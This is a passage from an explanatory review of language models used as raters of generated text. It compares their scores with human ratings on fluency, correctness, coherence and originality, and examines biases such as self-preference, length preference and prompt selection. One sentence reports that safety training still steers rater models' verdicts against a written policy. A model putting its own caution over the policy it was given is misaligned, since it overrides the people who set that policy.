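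The effect is probably larger in this study because it concerns isolated words rather than generated texts. A single borrowed word gives the model almost no clue to its language, whereas a set of triples has readable predicates and familiar names that help show what it means. A model that already knows the facts, such as which tower came first, doesn't need to work out the notation. The gains in the table are therefore a poor guide to how much a format description would help.

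### A test that would isolate the effect

An experiment could measure the effect with four versions of a rating prompt that differ only in whether they include the source and whether they explain the format. The texts and the rater stay the same. The invented scores below are average correctness ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, for sentences that are correct.

| | Format not explained | Format explained | Change |
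|---|---|---|---|
| Source hidden | 3.6 | 3.7 | +0.1 |
| Source shown | 4.0 | 4.8 | +0.8 |

With the source hidden, the rater has no triples to misread, so the rise of 0.1 must come from something else, such as the longer prompt. Subtracting this 0.1 from 0.8 leaves 0.7 as the effect of reading the source better. The rater should score naturalness in a separate prompt, and that score ought to be about the same in all four versions.

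Existing studies cover only some of these cases. When Huidrom and Belz had models compare summaries of basketball games, their prompt described the table of statistics behind the summaries but did not include it. The models judged coherence, grammar and repetition, which don't require the table. The study didn't test a prompt without the description, so the description's effect on those judgments is unknown.

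The test needs no human ratings if the researchers write the sentences themselves. Each triple gets one correct sentence and one with the relation reversed, so that they can count false alarms and missed errors separately. The example in the format description should use a relation that doesn't occur in the test, or the rater could copy the answer. Some triples should state a relation that works in both directions, such as "Tower A | adjacentTo | Tower B", for which the explanation should make no difference. Another prompt could explain the notation the wrong way round. A rater that relies on the explanation, rather than on the predicate's name or its own knowledge of the towers, would then reverse its verdicts. Invented names would prevent the rater from using such knowledge.

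The sample has to be fairly large. Suppose the explanation corrects 6 percent of the verdicts and makes another 1 percent wrong, a net gain of 5 percentage points. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) used 84 texts to compare versions of its prompt. With that many sentences, the gain would have a standard error of 2.8 points and could easily be mistaken for chance. With 400 sentences, the standard error would be 1.3 points. Repeating the unchanged prompt would show how many verdicts change when no explanation is added. The test should also include both small and large raters, because removing a few definitions affected Llama 3 8B and Command R+ so differently.

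## How closely do the scores match human ratings, and on which qualities?

In 2023, Chiang and Lee had three English teachers and several models rate the same 400 stories, half written by people and half by GPT-2. The table gives the teachers' and ChatGPT's average scores on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Quality | Teachers, human stories | Teachers, GPT-2 stories | ChatGPT, human stories | ChatGPT, GPT-2 stories |
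|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 3.76 | 3.56 | 3.83 | 2.98 |
| Cohesiveness | 4.29 | 3.19 | 3.55 | 2.48 |
| Enjoyment | 3.78 | 2.59 | 2.44 | 1.59 |
| Relevance to the prompt | 3.35 | 2.38 | 3.29 | 2.02 |

ChatGPT and the teachers both rated the human-written stories above GPT-2's on all four qualities, but they agreed much less on how high the scores should be. For enjoyment, ChatGPT's average was 1.34 points below the teachers' for the human-written stories and 1.00 below for GPT-2's. The size of the lead also differed. In grammar, the human-written stories led by 0.20 points in the teachers' ratings and 0.85 in ChatGPT's.

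Putting two groups of stories in the right order is easier than ordering the stories within a group. Chiang and Lee tested ordering within a group with text-davinci-003. The Kendall correlation between its ratings and the teachers' average ratings was between 0.12 and 0.22 for grammar, cohesiveness and enjoyment, and about 0.4 for relevance. For the enjoyment of human-written stories it was 0.19, which means that, leaving ties aside, the model and the teachers put about 60 percent of pairs in the same order, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

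The teachers also disagreed with one another. All three gave the same enjoyment score to 9.5 percent of the human-written stories and 3.5 percent of GPT-2's. If they had picked scores from 1 to 5 at random, all three would have matched 4 percent of the time. Three other teachers might have produced quite a different average, so no rater could have matched this average closely. A low correlation is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how well one person's scores correlate with other people's.

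### From recipes to research ideas

*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared ratings from 11 models with human ratings on 20 collections of texts. Where people had rated on a graded scale, GPT-4o's Spearman correlation with them averaged 0.50, ranging from 0.17 for one set of translations to 0.82 for the reasoning in maths problems. For some collections, the researchers also estimated how closely one person's ratings followed the average of all the raters.

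| Texts | GPT-4o | One person |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| News summaries | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| English–German translations | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Replies in conversations about set topics | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Replies in conversations with a persona | 0.22 | 0.61 |

GPT-4o's ratings followed the average human rating more closely than a single person's did on recipes, but much less closely on conversations. Task difficulty cannot explain this difference, because people agreed with one another about equally well on both. All the models also agreed with people more closely on human-written text than on generated text, though the two kinds of text came from different collections.

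These models are now outdated, and newer ones can do better. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas from AI systems on six qualities. On average, GPT-6 Astra's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with the experts' scores, while the experts' scores had a correlation of 0.57 with each other. With only 72 ideas, that difference could easily be chance. The weaker Qwen3.8-27B had an average correlation of 0.43 with the experts.

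Comparisons like this depend on whether the model's scores are set against one person or an average, since an average contains less random error. If any two people's scores have a correlation of r, one more person's scores will correlate with the average of k others at

r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r)

If two experts' ratings correlate at r = 0.57, another expert's ratings would correlate at 0.67 with the average of k = 3 experts. A model that reaches 0.59 with single experts is therefore as good as another expert, but 0.59 with the average of three is lower than another expert would reach.

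Small models can give consistent scores that still disagree with people's. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had Llama 3 8B rate 300 answers from 0 to 100. The model gave the same score three times in a row for 97.3 percent of the answers, but its Pearson correlation with human ratings was only 0.28, and its scores were 23 points too high on average.

### Experts and crowdworkers

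The correlation with human ratings also depends on which humans gave them. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) used 1,600 news summaries that 16 systems had written from the same 100 articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated every summary from 1 to 5. The table gives Pearson correlations, with Qwen2.5 32B as the rater model.

| Criterion | Model and experts | One expert and the other two | Model and crowd | One crowdworker and the other four |
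|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| Consistency with the article | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

The same scores match the experts' ratings fairly well but barely match the crowd's. The model is not the cause of this difference, because the experts' average ratings predicted the crowd's no better than the model did, with correlations of 0.01 to 0.07. The average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.55 for one 64 times its size, but the correlation with the crowd never exceeded 0.05.

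Each crowdworker's scores followed the other four's quite well, so the crowdworkers were not answering at random. But people agree whenever they respond to the same thing, even if it is not the quality they were asked about. Differences between the systems accounted for 18 to 34 percent of the variation in the experts' scores, but only about 1 percent in the crowdworkers' scores, no more than chance would produce. The article being summarized accounted for 11 to 16 percent of the variation in the crowdworkers' scores, compared with about 6 percent by chance. If crowdworkers liked every summary of a gripping rescue story and disliked every summary of a budget report, they would agree with one another, but their scores would not show which system writes better.

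However, the article explains only a small part of the crowd's agreement. About 83 percent of the variation in the crowd's average coherence scores was consistent between workers. Neither the article nor the system explains roughly 70 percent of the variation, which was consistent between workers but specific to individual summaries. Narayanan did not find the cause. A mistake in matching the crowd's scores to each article's summaries would produce a similar pattern, but nothing in the study shows that this happened.

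The experts agreed partly because they rated in two rounds and could see each other's earlier scores in the second. Krippendorff's α measures agreement and is 1 when ratings match perfectly and 0 when they match no better than chance. The experts' α rose from 0.41 in the first round to 0.71 in the second. The crowdworkers' α was 0.49, higher than the experts' in the first round.

In contrast, Bavaresco and colleagues found that every model's ratings were closer to those of non-experts than to those of experts. But their expert and non-expert ratings came from different collections, so differences in the texts and tasks may have caused this result. Narayanan's comparison used the same summaries for both panels, but it covered only one collection and one family of models.

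### Naturalness

Most comparisons measure fluency, which is close to naturalness in the looser sense of competent writing. In Narayanan's results, fluency scores had the lowest correlation with the experts' ratings. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, tested two other models on the same collection. On fluency, α was −0.42 for Gemma 3 27B and −0.11 for Qwen 3.5 27B, both worse than chance. On the other three criteria, it was between 0.48 and 0.64.

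A model can get a negative α without preferring clumsy sentences because α, unlike a correlation, also depends on the level of the scores. Suppose experts give four summaries 5, 5, 5 and 4, and a model gives them 3, 3, 3 and 2. Pearson's correlation is 1.00, but α calculated from squared differences is −0.47. A similar difference in level may have occurred here. The experts gave most of the summaries high marks for fluency, while the model's rubric required text without formatting problems. All the summaries were in lower case, and Haldar and colleagues think this may have reduced the model's scores.

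They also trained a simple statistical model to predict the experts' ratings from the rater's internal state just before it gave its score. For fluency, the predictions on new summaries reached an α of 0.56 for Gemma and 0.60 for Qwen. Part of the improvement comes from training on expert ratings, which corrects scores that are too high or too low overall. But predicting the expert ratings from the rater's output scores in the same way worked less well, so the internal states apparently contained information about fluency that the scores did not reflect.

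Agreement on fluency was much higher in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026), where people and a rater model scored 100 answers with the same rubric. Pearson's correlation was 0.86 and Spearman's was 0.75. A few badly garbled answers could produce this gap, because any rater can spot them and they raise Pearson's correlation more than Spearman's.

Human raters agree with the model less often on scores in the middle of the scale. In *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), two annotators checked Claude Sonnet 4.6's labels for 100 generated texts. They accepted 99 percent of its sentiment labels and 73 percent of its fluency scores, but only 55 percent of the fluency scores of 3. Because the annotators saw the model's answer before giving their own, these figures probably overstate the agreement.

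### Correctness

Correlations with human ratings are often highest for correctness, probably because the rater has something definite to check. For the same 100 answers from *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, Pearson's correlation for factuality was 0.88, and the average score was 3.21 from the model and 3.17 from people. Correlations can be even higher for texts written from structured data, but some of those compare whole systems rather than single texts.

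A model's correlation with human ratings can be high and still fall far short of a person's. Among Narayanan's four criteria, the model correlated best with the experts on consistency with the article, at 0.61, but a single expert reached 0.93. On relevance, the model's 0.59 was about as good as a single expert's 0.60. The experts' lead on consistency partly results from their second round, but the order of the criteria still differs considerably between the model and a single expert.

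Haldar and colleagues also found that the easier criterion depended on the model. Gemma's ratings matched the experts' more closely on consistency (α = 0.64) than on coherence (0.50), while Qwen's matched slightly better on coherence (0.59) than on consistency (0.53).

Correctness is much harder to judge when there is no source to check it against. Of the six qualities in *InsightPro*, both the experts and the models agreed least on soundness. It was also the only quality on which GPT-6 Astra matched the experts less well than they matched each other. Deciding whether a research plan would work takes knowledge that no single document contains, whereas a reader can check a summary against its article.

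### Coherence

On news summaries, agreement about coherence is moderate. Narayanan's model had a correlation of 0.57 with the experts, not far below a single expert's 0.72. Coherence was a fairer test than fluency because the experts' scores divided the summaries almost evenly into good and poor. When nearly every text gets a high score, the correlation depends largely on the few low scores.

Chat models may match human ratings less closely on stories than on summaries. In *Establishing the behavioral feasibility of a structured story-generation paradigm for neurophysiological research*, Kurry, Delichte and colleagues (2026) asked students to write a story excusing a late paper and to include hieroglyphics, a spaceship and a maze. ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the stories, and two people scored 30 of them. Agreement between the models' average scores and the people's was 0.41 for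 coherence, 0.49 for originality and 0.56 for elaboration, where 1 is perfect agreement. With only 30 stories, agreement on the total score could plausibly be anywhere from 0.18 to 0.73, so these figures can't reliably rank the three qualities. The stories also had to connect unrelated pictures, and raters may differ on how smooth such a story can be.

### What a rater of originality has to know

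Psychologists often test originality with the alternate uses task, in which people think of unusual uses for an object such as a brick. *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality* (Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues, 2026) lists what trained raters consider: how uncommon an idea is among the answers collected, how remote it is from ordinary thinking, and how clever it is.

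A rater can judge remoteness and cleverness from the answer itself, but not how common the answer is. Suppose 30 out of 100 people in one group suggest using a shoe as a plant pot, but only 1 out of 100 in another group does. The answer is common in the first group and rare in the second, but a model that sees one answer at a time has to score it the same way in both. People who read thousands of answers notice which ones are repeated.

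General chat models still follow human originality scores fairly well on this task. In *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026), Qwen3.6-27B rated 139 uses, and its rank correlation with the average of two human raters on originality was about 95 percent as high as the correlation between the two raters. Comparing the model with an average gave it an advantage. *Decoupled Analysis-Judging* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which a model agreed with people (Kendall correlation 0.49) more than they agreed with each other (0.39). It also cites a Pearson correlation of only 0.31 for a creative task with several steps.

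### Models trained on originality scores

Some scorers are trained on human ratings of earlier answers, which indirectly reflect what people found common. *Scoring German Alternate Uses Items Applying Large Language Models* (Saretzki, Knopf and colleagues, 2025) compares two such scorers, OCSAI and CLAUS, with GPT-4, which received only a definition of creativity and a scale. The data came from eight studies, with nearly 50,000 answers about 15 objects.

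| Scorer | Training on human ratings | Correlation with people | Range across studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCSAI | 27,000 answers | 0.66 | 0.52–0.79 |
| GPT-4 | None for this task | 0.55 | 0.34–0.70 |
| CLAUS | 136,621 answers | 0.46 | 0.36–0.51 |

Training on originality scores helped OCSAI, but CLAUS had far more of this training and did worse than GPT-4. The underlying model probably matters too. OCSAI is built on GPT-4o mini, while CLAUS is built on a much older kind of language model.

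GPT-4 did about as well as a typical human rater. In the five studies with at least three human raters, Saretzki and colleagues measured how closely each rater followed the combined ratings. The average was 0.74 for people, 0.74 for GPT-4, 0.80 for OCSAI and 0.66 for CLAUS. But the results varied widely with the object. GPT-4's correlation with people was 0.20 for car tyres in one study and 0.84 for pens in another, so an average over many objects is a poor predictor of how well a scorer will do on a new one. Translating the answers into English made almost no difference to GPT-4.

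### Short ideas and long answers

All the answers in the German data came from people, but Domanti and colleagues also collected generated ones. They asked 81 students, and ChatGPT-4o in 81 separate sessions, to suggest uses for a shoe and a fork. Two trained people scored all 4,813 answers without knowing who had written them. OCSAI, CLAUS and GPT-4o then scored the same answers.

ChatGPT tended to describe its ideas in more detail. An example from earlier work begins "Portable Zen Garden" and then explains how to fill the shoe with sand and make a rake from toothpicks. Domanti and colleagues therefore had the three automatic scorers rate the answers again with only the core idea left, such as the first three words of that example. The table shows the average scores on a scale from 1 to 5, with the students split into a more original half and a less original half.

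| Rater and version | ChatGPT's answers | Less original students | More original students |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, full answers | 1.99 | 1.96 | 2.11 |
| GPT-4o, full answers | 3.49 | 2.37 | 3.07 |
| GPT-4o, core ideas | 2.06 | 2.04 | 2.78 |
| OCSAI, full answers | 2.87 | 2.62 | 2.70 |
| OCSAI, core ideas | 2.77 | 2.46 | 2.80 |
| CLAUS, full answers | 3.31 | 2.96 | 3.09 |
| CLAUS, core ideas | 3.02 | 2.95 | 3.10 |

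With full answers, all three automatic scorers rated ChatGPT above both groups of students, while people rated it between the two groups. With core ideas, GPT-4o's average score for ChatGPT fell by 1.43 points, and the more original students scored higher than ChatGPT. The two trained scorers' ratings changed much less. At least for GPT-4o, much of the apparent preference for machine-written ideas was therefore a preference for detail.

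The comparison with the more original students is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers split the students separately for each rater, using that rater's own scores, so the upper half was bound to score well. The reversal in GPT-4o's scores does not depend on this split. GPT-4o scored both halves below ChatGPT on full answers, but on core ideas its average score for all students was between 2.04 and 2.78, almost certainly above ChatGPT's 2.06.

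It is less clear which of GPT-4o's scores were better. People did not rate the core ideas, and might have lowered their scores too if they had. Cutting the sand and the rake may also remove some of the originality along with the padding, because they are part of what makes a shoe into a Zen garden. The human scores are also a coarse standard, because 94 percent of them were exactly 2.

### When the correlation hides the chatbots

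A scorer can follow human ratings closely across a whole collection and still misjudge the generated texts in it. In *Artificial muses*, Haase and Hanel (2023) gave the alternate uses task to 100 people and five now-outdated chatbots. Six people and a trained automatic scorer rated the answers. For each of the five objects, the human and automatic scores had a correlation between 0.78 and 0.94. These figures are higher than those in the German study partly because Haase and Hanel averaged the scores for each participant's answers before comparing them, which evens out errors on single answers.

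For two of the objects, however, the human raters and the trained scorer disagreed about whether people or chatbots were more original.

| Object | Human raters: people | Human raters: chatbots | Trained scorer: people | Trained scorer: chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fork | 2.37 | 1.78 | 2.78 | 3.01 |
| Tyre | 2.36 | 2.62 | 2.51 | 2.02 |

The correlations could be high because the 100 people contributed almost all of the data. A scorer could rank the people well and misplace all five chatbots with little effect on the correlation. Five chatbots are also too few to estimate averages with much confidence. Of the four differences in the table, only the human raters' difference for the fork was statistically significant.

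GPT-4 came out after the main analysis, and only the trained scorer rated its ideas, because Haase and Hanel expected human raters to guess where the ideas came from. The scorer rated GPT-4 above about 90 of the 100 people. That result depends on the scorer rating chatbots' ideas accurately, and those were the ideas on which its ratings had differed from human ratings.

### Stories and practical ideas

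In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) took 100 human-written stories from the collection that Chiang and Lee used and added 100 written by five recent models. The quality gap that the teachers saw in 2023 no longer appeared. People gave the human-written stories an average of 3.13 for originality and the generated ones 3.18. The rater model gave the human-written stories an average of 4.68 and every generated story a 5.

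The model gave every generated story a 5, so its scores cannot help anyone choose among them. Its scores for the human-written stories varied but correlated only weakly with people's scores, with a Kendall's correlation of 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. The model's creativity scores were most closely related to its own scores for elaboration, whereas people's were more closely related to novelty, originality and surprise. This is consistent with GPT-4o's tendency to favor detail in the alternate uses task.

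Chat models agreed moderately with human raters on the creativity of practical ideas, such as ways to save water. In *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), six small or older chat models rated 1,103 such ideas. The models' ratings correlated with the average of three trained raters at between 0.41 (Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) and 0.52 (GPT-4.1 mini). The average of all six models' ratings correlated at 0.50. If the models' errors had been independent, this average should have matched the human ratings better than any single model did, so the models probably shared many errors.

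People may also use information that has little effect on models' ratings. In another experiment, Lyu and colleagues presented 15 products from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter with and without details of their social, market and reputational context. The details significantly changed people's creativity ratings but left the models' largely the same. Whether this is a flaw in the models depends on what the score is meant to measure. A team rating originality, for example, may not want a famous brand to affect the score.

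### How many points the scale has

If people give the café sentence a 4 and a model gives it a 5, they disagree on a five-point scale but agree that the sentence is good. Merging points on the scale therefore raises agreement without improving any of the ratings. Huang, Kwak and colleagues (2024) showed how large this effect can be in *ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans*. They had people and GPT-3.5 Turbo, now outdated, rate 300 written explanations from 1 to 7, then sorted the same ratings into two, three or seven classes.

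The table gives the clarity results as F1 scores, which are 1 when every class matches. The figures in brackets, calculated from the reported gains, are the scores for always choosing the most common class.

| What the text explained | Two classes | Three classes | Seven classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A logical relation | 0.85 (0.67) | 0.77 (0.43) | 0.51 (0.16) |
| Whether a claim was true | 1.00 (0.91) | 0.90 (0.84) | 0.58 (0.50) |
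| Why a post was hateful | 0.95 (0.96) | 0.81 (0.71) | 0.46 (0.23) |

Huang and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT does well only on coarse scales, but the figures in brackets suggest that the coarse scale made agreement look better mainly because nearly all the texts fell into one class. For explanations of hateful posts, the score of 0.95 with two classes is slightly worse than calling every explanation clear would achieve. The score with seven classes is only 0.46, but that is twice what giving every explanation the same rating would achieve. The experiment also does not show how agreement would change if the prompt itself asked for a scale with fewer points, because the model always rated from 1 to 7.

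A finer scale in the prompt does not guarantee finer scores. Saretzki and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a number from 10 to 50, and it mostly answered 10, 15, 20, 30, 35 or 50. *Breaking Homogeneity* points out that whole-number scores also limit exact agreement with an average of several people's ratings. If two people give an idea a 2 and a 3, their average is 2.5, and a model restricted to whole numbers is off by at least half a point. This affects rank correlation less, because the model can still rank the idea nearly correctly.

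The measure of agreement should suit the decision the scores are used for. A team that publishes every text above a pass mark can reduce the scale to pass and fail, provided it compares the resulting agreement with what it would get by passing every text. A team that wants to pick the best of ten stories needs the correlation between model scores and human ratings within such sets, because high agreement on pass and fail doesn't help it choose if all ten stories pass.

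## What are the risks of treating the model as an objective rater?

A rater model's scores can be biased even though it has nothing to gain from either system in a comparison and doesn't get tired. Scoring the same text a hundred times doesn't reveal this bias, because repetition shows only how much the scores vary by chance. If a model adds 0.3 to every text in a style it favours, averaging the hundred scores removes the random variation but leaves the 0.3. In Tiwari's test, Llama 3 8B repeated nearly all its scores exactly and still agreed poorly with people.

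A preference of this kind cancels out if it raises both systems' scores equally, but it distorts the comparison if one system's texts have more of what the rater favours, such as familiar phrasing or extra length.

### The rater's own kind of writing

Liu and colleagues raised this concern in 2023, using news articles that each had one summary by a freelance writer and one by GPT-3.5. People had already compared the two summaries of each article. GPT-4 gave GPT-3.5's summaries a higher average score when people had preferred them, when people had judged the two equally good, and even when people had preferred the freelancer's. The gaps were small, since all the averages were between 3.75 and 4, and both models are now outdated.

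The researchers offer two explanations. The first is that people agreed so little about these summaries (Krippendorff's α was 0.07) that their verdicts were close to random. The summaries they preferred may therefore have been hardly better than the rest, and an unbiased rater could have put GPT-3.5 slightly ahead in every group. The second is that models use the same criteria to write summaries as to rate them.

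It is debatable whether the second explanation describes a bias. If a model has learned what readers like, it will write that way and rate such writing highly, so its preference for its own texts will be correct. Murugadoss and colleagues found some support for this view. Texts that were more probable under a model, word by word, also tended to get higher human ratings for writing quality. Familiar wording is therefore a rough sign of quality, but a rater that relies on it will underrate a good text with unusual wording.

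Tutone and colleagues' rater model gave every generated story a perfect score. People found those stories no more original than the human-written ones, which makes the scores harder to explain by quality.

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) cites work that links self-preference to how familiar a text is to the model, not only to which model family wrote it. If familiarity is the cause, a rater from another company may share the preference, because companies train their models on much of the same text.

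DeShong and colleagues compared each rater with a control rater to separate favouritism from quality. Suppose a Qwen rater gives Qwen's answers an average of 4.3 and a rival's answers 4.0, while the control gives them 4.1 and 4.0. Qwen's lead is 0.3 under its own rater and 0.1 under the control. The 0.1 estimates the real difference in quality, and the remaining 0.2 is possible favouritism. If the control has the same preferences as the Qwen rater, this method will underestimate the favouritism.

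The researchers applied the test to feedback that two small models, Granite-4.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, wrote for dental hygiene students. Five raters scored the feedback on 200 scenarios for seven qualities, and none favoured its own family by the researchers' criterion. The small models had learned from examples by Claude Sonnet 5, and no rater met the criterion for favouring that source either. The test covered a single task without expert ratings, and 200 scenarios could be too few to detect a small preference.

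### Length and learned tastes

Zarei and colleagues' raters usually preferred the longer of two summaries, and people can have the same preference. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) had 208 people write captions for 20 images each. GPT-4o and three graduate students graded every caption from 0 to 9, with up to three points each for interest, effort and accuracy. An extra 100 characters raised GPT-4o's grades by about 0.5 points and the students' grades by about 1 point.

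Longer captions often contain more detail and show more effort, so rewarding them made sense under these criteria. But rewarding length would be a mistake when rating how concise a summary is. Length can also affect a model's ratings more than people's, as it did when GPT-4o rated ChatGPT's detailed ideas in Domanti and colleagues' experiment.

Training can also make a rater favor some subject matter over others. In 2023, Chiang and Lee noticed that ChatGPT gave violent or rude stories low marks for likability. Some readers dislike such stories too, but a team using these ratings to compare two systems that write crime fiction could choose the one that writes about milder crimes. That version of ChatGPT is outdated, but more recent tests by Alloula and colleagues, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, suggest that safety training still influences verdicts even when a written policy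 calls for something else.

### Choosing the prompt after seeing the scores

A researcher's choices can favour one system even if the rater does not. Suppose a researcher compares systems A and B with three reasonable rating prompts.

| Prompt | System A | System B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.2 | 4.0 | +0.2 |
| Second | 3.6 | 3.8 | −0.2 |
| Third | 3.9 | 3.8 | +0.1 |
| Average | 3.90 | 3.87 | +0.03 |

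A paper that reports only the scores from the first prompt would show A ahead by 0.2. A's average lead across all three prompts is 0.03, and A is behind under the second. Readers would have no reason to suspect this, because the first prompt is sensible.

Even an honest researcher who expects A to win may suspect the second prompt's wording because of its result, and rewrite it. The same researcher leaves the first prompt's wording alone because its result looks right.

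Suppose A and B are equally good, and each prompt shifts A's lead by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.2. With three prompts, the chance that at least one puts A ahead is 1 − (½)³, or 87.5 percent. If the shifts follow a bell curve, A's largest lead averages 0.17 with three prompts and 0.31 with ten. A researcher who tries ten prompts and reports the one most favourable to A will therefore typically show a clear lead for A, even though it is no better than B.

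Rating more texts doesn't solve this, because a prompt's shift affects all of them. If A's lead has a standard deviation of s between texts and d between prompts, then with n texts and k prompts the standard error of the average lead is roughly

√(s²/n + d²/k)

With s = 1, d = 0.2 and one prompt, the standard error is 0.21 for 400 texts and still 0.20 for 4,000. With 400 texts and ten prompts, it is 0.08. A researcher who used 400 texts and one prompt, and considered only the variation between texts, would calculate a standard error of 0.05, which would make the lead of 0.2 look firmly established.

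### When a system revises on the rater's feedback

A biased score in a paper misleads the paper's readers. When a system uses the rater's feedback to rewrite texts, the rater's mistakes end up in the texts. Kumar and colleagues measured this with instructions whose requirements a program can check, such as length, format and keywords. A model wrote 1,080 responses to instructions with 1,664 requirements in total. It then revised them once, either using a rater's feedback or with only an instruction to revise, and the program checked the results.

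The researchers repeated the experiment with factual questions and arithmetic problems. When the material was withheld, the rater received only the response for instructions and arithmetic. For factual questions, it also received the question, but not the facts the answer had to match.

| | Instructions: requirements met | Questions: answers correct | Arithmetic: solutions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
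| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Feedback from a rater without the material | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Told only to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Feedback from a rater with the material | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Feedback from the checking program | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On the instructions, feedback from the rater without the material was worse than no feedback. When told only to revise, the model fixed 98 requirements it had missed and broke 56 it had met. With this rater's feedback, it fixed 90 and broke 331. The rater had wrongly complained about 185 of those 331, and the model broke the other 146 while changing something else. In a test on 300 of the responses, the share of requirements met fell from 85 percent to 73, 71 and then 68 over three rounds.

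Many teams might leave out part of the task when they prompt a rater, though few would leave out all of it. For example, a company's standing instructions to its model are often separate from the user's request. When the rater's prompt included the request but not the checkable requirements, the share of those requirements met still fell by 8 points, and two repeats gave almost the same result.

Revision itself causes some of the damage in the table. On arithmetic, telling the model only to revise was the worst option, because it made 69 of 265 correct solutions wrong. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model can reread an instruction to check its work but has nothing more to consult when checking a finished calculation. On the factual questions, revising with the rater's feedback caused about the same loss as revising without it. Only the results on the instructions therefore support the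 finding that feedback can be worse than none.

In another test on the 300 responses, giving the model only a score from 1 to 5 as feedback raised the share of requirements met by 3.6 percentage points, less than the 5.9-point gain when the researchers told it to revise without any feedback.

Developers can also use a rater's scores to train a model. Liu and colleagues warned that a rater's bias toward machine-written text could then reinforce itself, since the model would learn to write whatever the rater scores highly. This is not inevitable. In *AutoMetrics*, Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fitted automatic scores to human ratings and found that optimizing a system on those scores worked as well as optimizing it on results that a program could verify.

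### When people know that a model will grade them

People may write differently when they expect a model to rate their writing. In the caption experiment, run in November 2024, Almog and colleagues told 105 randomly chosen participants that ChatGPT would grade them and the other 103 that a person would. Each caption in the top 30 percent for its image earned a dollar. Participants who expected ChatGPT pasted text into 20.1 percent of their captions, compared with 10.4 percent for those who expected a person. The ChatGPT group also wrote more (251 characters against 229) in less time (85 seconds against 94).

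Pasted text suggests outside help, but not necessarily from a chatbot. When the researchers asked directly, 13 of the 208 participants said they had used a tool like ChatGPT. The researchers then offered participants a dollar for correctly predicting whether detection software would flag any of their own captions as machine-written, and 29 predicted it would.

The difference in pasting between the two groups is less certain than it looks from the number of captions. Twenty-six people pasted text in at least 18 of their 20 captions and produced roughly three quarters of all the pasted captions. The groups differ by about 200 pasted captions, as many as ten such people would produce. If each person counts as one observation, the difference is only a little more than two standard errors.

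The students graded the group that expected ChatGPT slightly higher, 5.07 against 4.97, but that group's captions were also 22 characters longer. At 1 point per 100 characters, the extra length accounts for 0.22 points, so for captions of equal length the group did about 0.12 points worse. GPT-4o graded this group lower even before adjusting for length, at 6.05 against 6.32, and the adjustment widens the gap from 0.27 to about 0.38. GPT-4o still graded the group lower when the researchers tried several prompts and temperature settings.

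Almog and colleagues suggest that quality was lower with ChatGPT as the grader because people may care more about a person's approval. When asked how happy a high score made them, apart from the money, participants gave an average rating of 4.41 out of 5 with a human grader and 4.09 with ChatGPT. Pasting does not explain the lower quality, because the students gave pasted captions higher grades. A belief that ChatGPT is lenient does not explain it either, because participants competed for the bonus only against others with the same kind of grader.

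Studies that compare generated texts with human-written ones can be affected if the writers know that a model will rate their work. The human texts may then be longer and less careful than they would otherwise have been, and some may be partly machine-written.

### Would a stronger model be objective?

Stronger models agree more closely with people on many criteria, but not all. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Four experienced researchers scored each group of proposals independently, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

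The human verdicts needed a lot of filtering before they could serve as a standard. Researchers agreed on an estimated 53 percent of pairs before the discussions, barely better than guessing. Agreement was 68 percent for verdicts they felt strongly about after discussion. Keeping only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale raised agreement to 77 percent and left 92 pairs.

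The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal in 60 percent of these pairs. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points, so the model's true rate could be between 50 percent, which is chance, and 70 percent. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. Fable 5 did better, at 69 percent, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how directly each one answers it.

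Baig and colleagues take both findings as signs that future models could close the gap. A model that guessed on 92 pairs would usually score between 40 and 60 percent, and almost all the models they tested scored in that range.

The test may have been unfair to the models. A commenter in an online discussion of *TASTE* objected that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that Fable 5 wrote very little before answering and could not search the web. More time might change both the researchers' verdicts and the model's.

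Low agreement with experts doesn't prove that a model is wrong, because the benchmark compares its verdicts with the experts' preferences, not with how the research would turn out. But a team cannot assume that a model that does well on general tests will rate proposals as experts would.

### Safeguards and the evidence for them

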